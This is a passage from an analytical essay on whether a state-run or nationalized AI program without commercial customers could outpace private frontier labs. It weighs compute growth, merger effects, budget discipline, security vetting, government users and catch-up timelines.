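| New public agency | None | None | From government staff, or from free public access | Only after it has built or bought a good model |
| Merged companies, products closed | Ends | Ends | Old records remain but go out of date | Continues at once |
| State-funded companies that keep selling | Continues | Continues, perhaps stronger | Continues | Continues |

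### A new agency

An agency would take time to open, and its rivals would keep growing in the meantime. It might order twice a company's current research compute and need 18 months to get it running. If the company's research compute grew fourfold a year, it would have grown eightfold by then, and the agency would start with a quarter as much as the company. To start with twice as much, the agency would have to order 16 times the company's current amount.

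A state program would also have to hire researchers, and most US federal salaries stop at roughly $200,000 a year. In a March 2026 article for The Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, that governments have a poor record with advanced software, and that private companies built the strongest models even in China. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises his article.

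A state program could avoid the federal pay limit by using a contractor, as the government did when the University of California ran Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project. A contractor today could pay far more than a federal agency. But money alone might not be enough. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, criticises a proposal for publicly run AI for treating talent as something a government can simply buy. Meta's experience supports that criticism. It hired leading researchers at enormous cost and still did not regain a place beside the top American developers, as jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*

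The same essay gives a reason for optimism that a government could recruit excellent people. OpenAI did so as a nonprofit, when it could offer them little chance of getting rich. A government with a mission that researchers believed in might do the same, as one did in the 1940s. It would be harder now, because researchers would be turning down a fortune, which those who joined OpenAI in 2016 were not.

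A new agency could still catch up cheaply by copying published methods and using commercial models in its research. But it would trail for its first few years, and during that time it could not make the best models arrive sooner.

### Merging the companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something closer to a merger. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast that some form of government project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He expected alarming demonstrations and the discovery of Chinese spying to persuade Washington that no startup should control superintelligence. The leading companies would then "voluntarily" merge, or form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress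 would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner's chapter is mostly about security and who should be in command. He argues that a government project would be fast because it would gather the best scientists, use every available chip and build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time. He offers no evidence for that construction speed, and concedes that governments start slowly. The physicist Leo Szilard thought official sluggishness delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. During a two-year delay, a company whose compute quadruples yearly would multiply it by 16.

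By December 2026 no such project existed. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the United States is not close to formal nationalization and predicts more official control over companies that stay private. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay replying to forecasts like Aschenbrenner's, predicts the same gradual path. Aschenbrenner's forecast covers another two years, so it could still come true.

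The pooling argument is stronger than the construction argument. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together had about three and a half times OpenAI's compute. Under Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a merged project with that much compute but only OpenAI's staff would do research 1.76 times as fast as OpenAI. If the merger also increased the research staff by 75%, research would be 2.4 times as fast. These figures don't count any chips diverted from serving customers, but they somewhat overstate the benefit of merging, because the companies already learn from one another's papers, products and departing employees.

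Pooling would also end some duplicated work, because each company now runs experiments that its rivals have already run in secret. A merged laboratory could share those results on its first day.

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that combining Western compute would speed up American development, but they list several effects that could cancel the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent projects might produce fewer new ideas. China might respond by centralizing its own work, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell whether these effects would outweigh the gain.

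These objections have different implications for speed. A faster Chinese project would shrink an American lead without slowing American research, and the world's best models would improve sooner. A blockade would slow everyone who buys Taiwanese chips, including private companies. Bureaucracy and lost ideas are the objections specific to the merged laboratory. They would have to make its researchers about 43 percent less productive to cancel the gain from the extra compute.

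Disruption from the merger could slow research for a while. jhallard argues that successful teams depend on particular combinations of people, leaders and goals, which are hard to put back together. Suppose the merger stopped research for six months. At 1.76 times OpenAI's old speed, the new laboratory would need about eight months after restarting to catch up with where OpenAI would have been without the merger. At 2.4 times, it would need a little over four. The laboratory might never make up the loss if half the researchers left, or if its staff spent two years arguing about which company's software to keep.

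### Permits, power and deadlines

Unlike a company, a government running its own program can overrule local objections to a data center, give the site priority for electricity, and put its own orders for turbines and transformers ahead of everyone else's.

If the government took six months off every construction project, each batch of chips would start running six months earlier. The program would stay six months ahead of its old schedule, but its compute would not grow faster from one year to the next. To raise the growth rate, the government would have to keep shortening construction or increase the supply of chips and power.

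The government could also help private developers in the same way. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for companies to build AI data centers on. Fast permits are therefore an argument for government help, which does not require the government to own the laboratory or close its products to customers.

Freedom from product deadlines is more specific to a program without customers. Researchers could spend a year on a method that doesn't improve the current model, and nobody would reassign them to fix a chatbot before a launch. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence largely for this reason, but the company hasn't yet released anything that would show the benefit. Political deadlines might also replace commercial ones. Officials who had persuaded Congress to spend $100 billion would want a success to announce before the next budget vote.

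### Paying companies that keep selling

American politicians have so far talked more about owning part of the AI companies than about running them. In June 2026, President Trump was interested in making the public a partner in the companies, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50 percent public stake, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July, Sam Altman was suggesting that leading developers give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

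None of this would necessarily speed up AI development, because a company that gives away existing shares receives no money for chips or staff. If the government bought new shares, the effect could be large. At Anthropic's early December valuation of $1.4 trillion, selling a 5 percent stake in new shares would raise about $74 billion, enough to pay for nearly two years of compute at its third-quarter spending rate.

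The effect of public money on a company's research would depend on what the company was short of. OpenAI had trouble finding investors in the autumn of 2026, so public money could have paid for compute it would otherwise have lacked. Anthropic already had more than $130 billion in cash and was paying a premium for scarce chips, so another $74 billion might mainly have helped it outbid other developers for them. The state would do more for the whole field by paying for new power plants and chip factories.

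This design keeps all four loops and needs no merger or new team, but officials could slow development by adding conditions. *Soft Nationalization* argues that the US government will by default avoid measures that inhibit American AI research, because it sees AI leadership as a matter of national security. Events in 2026 partly support this. The Cairo Review describes a June executive order that lets the government see new models up to 30 days before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rejects a licensing system. But the government also caused access to Claude Fable 5 to be restricted for a time, because it believed users could bypass the model's safeguards.

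Both measures affect when customers get a model. The developer's own researchers can keep using it in the meantime, so the measures slow research mainly by reducing revenue. Government direction would slow research more if it moved chips or people to other work, or if it favored a weaker company for political reasons.

Hadshar and Davidson also describe a compromise between a merger and commercial competition. One central project would do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers' money and data would go to those companies, so the central project would be as cut off from the market as a state agency unless it charged for the models and required the companies to pass on what they learned from users.

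### When to stop a failing project

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms that could expect the government to cover their losses, a condition he called a soft budget constraint. A firm with a hard budget constraint must cut costs or close when it runs out of money.

Even a sensible funder can end up paying more for a project than it is worth. Suppose a laboratory says a new training method will cost $2 billion and be worth $3 billion. After spending the $2 billion, it asks for another $2 billion to finish. The funder would not have started a $4 billion project worth $3 billion, but the first $2 billion is gone and another $2 billion will now buy something worth $3 billion, so it pays. Researchers who foresee this have less reason to be frank about the cost at the start. If the funder had no second $2 billion to give, they would have to seek the money from someone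 who knew less about the project and wanted better terms, so they would propose fewer such projects.

Weak projects would slow a state program by tying up chips and people. If the program had twice a company's research compute but used a third of it on work the company would have stopped, it would have only a third more useful compute than the company.

Frontier companies probably don't face a much harder budget constraint at present than a state program would. OpenAI has lost money for years, Google's advertising covers losses at DeepMind, and Anthropic raised far more than it has spent. But their managers do have other uses for their chips. When OpenAI closed its video generator, its coding agent was growing fast and needed capacity. Demand from paying customers made it obvious that the weaker product was using chips the coding agent needed.

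A state program could judge its research without sales by using standard tests to check whether each model solves more hard problems than the last. It would know within months if a new training method had failed. The tests would be less useful for choosing between a model that writes better proofs and one that is better at running a long office project. Prices help a company make that choice, but they steer it toward the skills customers will pay for, which may not be the ones that speed up research most.

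Governments can also commit themselves to stopping projects. South Korea planned from the start to drop the weakest teams from its contest. It is less clear whether officials would drop the only team they had. Congress kept paying for the Manhattan Project when the cost reached 15 times the first estimate. That soft budget constraint helped because the project worked, but it would have led to more wasted money if the bomb had been impossible.

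### Losing competitors

Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute's commentary, regards markets as a discovery process in which companies try different ideas and competition shows which ones work. If the government part-owned the companies, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support.

If five companies each try a different method with an independent 30 percent chance of success, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A single program that backs one of these methods has a 30 percent chance, but it could fund all five, much as the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. Hadshar and Davidson also note that teams inside one project might still race each other.

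The head of a merged program can close all five internal teams if a senior scientist thinks the idea is hopeless, but no one had that power over the whole industry. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei both left OpenAI to start companies with different plans, whereas a researcher who disagreed with the country's only program would have nowhere to take the idea.

Evidence from medicine suggests that large organisations benefit from small independent ones. Guo, Huang and colleagues found that big drug companies that had more research alliances with small independent firms also invented more new medicines. This is a correlation, and companies with better research may attract more partners. A state program could also form alliances if its security rules allowed them, so the loss of competition would hurt a secret merger most and state-funded companies least.

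### Secrecy and sabotage

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated every American frontier laboratory. It calls for much tighter protection, though it admits that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Better security would stop a rival from copying the program's work, but it would not speed up the program's own research, and some precautions would slow it down.

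Researchers who are allowed to discuss only their own part of a project miss ideas from the rest of it. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, persuaded the army to let scientists there talk freely across divisions, because the work would otherwise have taken longer. A program that merged the AI companies might have less internal secrecy than there is between the companies today, but more secrecy towards outsiders. Its staff could share Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods with each other, but could not easily hire a visiting researcher, ask a university for help or try an outside tool.

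Vetting would also reduce the number of people a state program could employ. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which objects to a crash program, notes that many researchers in American AI are Chinese nationals. If a program excluded 30 percent of its potential researchers, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would be 18 percent slower. Doubling the compute would more than make up for this, making progress 12 percent faster than with the full staff and the original compute. However, the formula treats all researchers as equally good, and the excluded group might include some of the best.

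Hendrycks and colleagues' main objection is that if one country tried to build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance, rivals would spy on the project and could sabotage its training runs or even attack its data centers. They think this threat deters any country from trying, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike.

Interference by rivals would make a state program slower than companies only if rivals treated the two differently. They might, since a program announced as a race for superintelligence looks more threatening than a firm selling office software. But if a foreign government thought Anthropic was about to build superintelligence, it would have the same reason to interfere. The paper's objection therefore applies more to the goal of building superintelligence than to the lack of customers.

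Defending a state program against an attack could delay it more than the attack would. Burying data centers to protect them would make them take three to five times as long to build, according to the paper. If an ordinary site takes two years, a buried one takes at least six. In those four extra years, a company building above ground would multiply its compute by 39 if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year. A state program that put all its new chips underground would almost certainly fall behind.

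### Officials, soldiers and scientists as users

A state program without customers could still have government employees as users. The US government employs roughly 2 million civilians and 1.3 million active-duty troops. If each had three conversations a day with a model, they would have about 10 million a day, and a fault that occurs once in a million conversations would appear around ten times daily. At five messages per conversation, they would produce enough messages in about three days to detect a 1 percent change in a reaction as rare as the hearts on Meta's chatbot. ChatGPT has several hundred times as many users, but a government workforce is large enough for most tests.

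Federal staff also do varied work, such as treating patients, writing software, inspecting factories and settling tax disputes. Scientists at the national laboratories could be especially useful, because they bring problems that are hard for the best models and can tell when an answer is wrong. Their corrections would resemble the expert feedback that companies pay for, with the advantage that the scientists need the results.

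Some agencies already use frontier models for difficult work. The Cairo Review cites June 2026 reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But an intelligence agency can't freely give a developer its conversations with the model, and a model trained on them might reveal secrets to anyone who asked the right question. The developer may learn only that the model failed, without seeing the task.

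Soldiers and officials are also captive users, whereas a programmer who dislikes one coding agent can switch to another the same day. If a department requires its staff to use the state's model, high use is weak evidence that the model is good, because people who find it useless may open it just to satisfy their managers. The program would do better to let agencies choose between its model and commercial ones, and to record their reasons. If the agencies also paid from their own budgets, they would be customers, and some of the sales loop would return.

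Feedback from government staff would still have gaps. These staff are all adults with jobs, most of them work in English, and few would use an office system to ask about a divorce or write a children's story. Free public access would fill those gaps, but it would use some of the compute the program had saved by not serving customers.

### When a rival would catch up

How long a one-time gain in research compute keeps a program ahead depends on how fast it grows afterwards. If the program starts with *m* times its rival's research compute and multiplies it by *a* each year, while the rival multiplies its own by *b*, the rival draws level after

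*t* = ln *m* / ln(*b*/*a*)

years. With *m* at 2, *a* at 3 and *b* at 4, that is ln 2 / ln(4/3), or 2.4 years. If the program only doubles each year, the rival needs one year. The table assumes that the rival grows fourfold throughout.

| Program's starting advantage | Program grows 3× a year | 2× a year | 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the research compute | 2.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
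| 3.5 times | 4.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 7 times | 6.8 years | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |

A state program the size of OpenAI in 2025 would have had twice OpenAI's research compute if it had served no customers. Merging the five leading American developers would give 3.5 times OpenAI's research compute, and closing all their products would raise that to 7 times. The "rival" after such a merger is OpenAI as it would have been if the government had left it alone. On a flat budget, a program's compute would grow roughly 1.3 times a year as chips improve.

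The longest catch-up times in the table are too short if the rival's compute growth slows. No company can quadruple its compute every year for seven years when the world's supply grows more slowly. A rival that slowed to 2.5-fold annual growth would never catch a program growing threefold. To stay ahead, however, the program would need a public budget that could triple its compute every year, and Apollo's funding grew at a similar rate only briefly.

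When the rival first matches the program's research compute, it will still lag in capability, because the program keeps the better methods it found while it had more compute. With equal staff and Greenblatt's formula, the rival overtakes the program in accumulated software progress after about 3.7 years if the program's compute triples each year, and after 1.8 years if it doubles each year. These estimates assume that both start with equally good methods and that neither can copy the other. A rival that could copy would catch up sooner.

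### If AI takes over the research first

The race could be settled before those dates if AI systems begin to do most of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that research running ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into a year. A program that reached that speed three months before its rival would make 30 months' worth of ordinary progress in that time. The rival's faster-growing budget might then come too late to close the gap.

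Extra compute would also speed up progress more at that stage. While people do the research, doubling the chips makes progress only 1.37 times as fast. Once AI does it, progress could double, because twice the chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. The program would then be about to lose its early advantage in compute just when that advantage mattered most.

A program that began in January 2027 with twice its rival's research compute would stay ahead until mid-2029 if its compute tripled each year, or until January 2028 if it doubled. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Aschenbrenner expected research to take off in 2028 or 2029, by which time a program whose compute only doubled each year would have lost its lead. If full automation of research arrives later still, or needs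 more new chips than either side has, which side is faster will depend on when the rival's compute overtakes the program's.

The program would also have to reach automation first, and the companies have a head start. The same forecasters estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That is more than the 1.37 times an agency would get from doubling its compute, so an agency that doubled its compute but lacked comparable AI research assistants would still be slower from its first day. It could close much of the gap by renting the companies' released models, but it would then depend on the firms it was trying to beat, which use their newest models before anyone else can.

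A merged program would start with those models and the people who know how to use them. It is the only design without customers that could plausibly be ahead when automated research arrives. But if the merger happened in 2027, the months of disruption might coincide with that arrival, when each lost month would set the program back the most.
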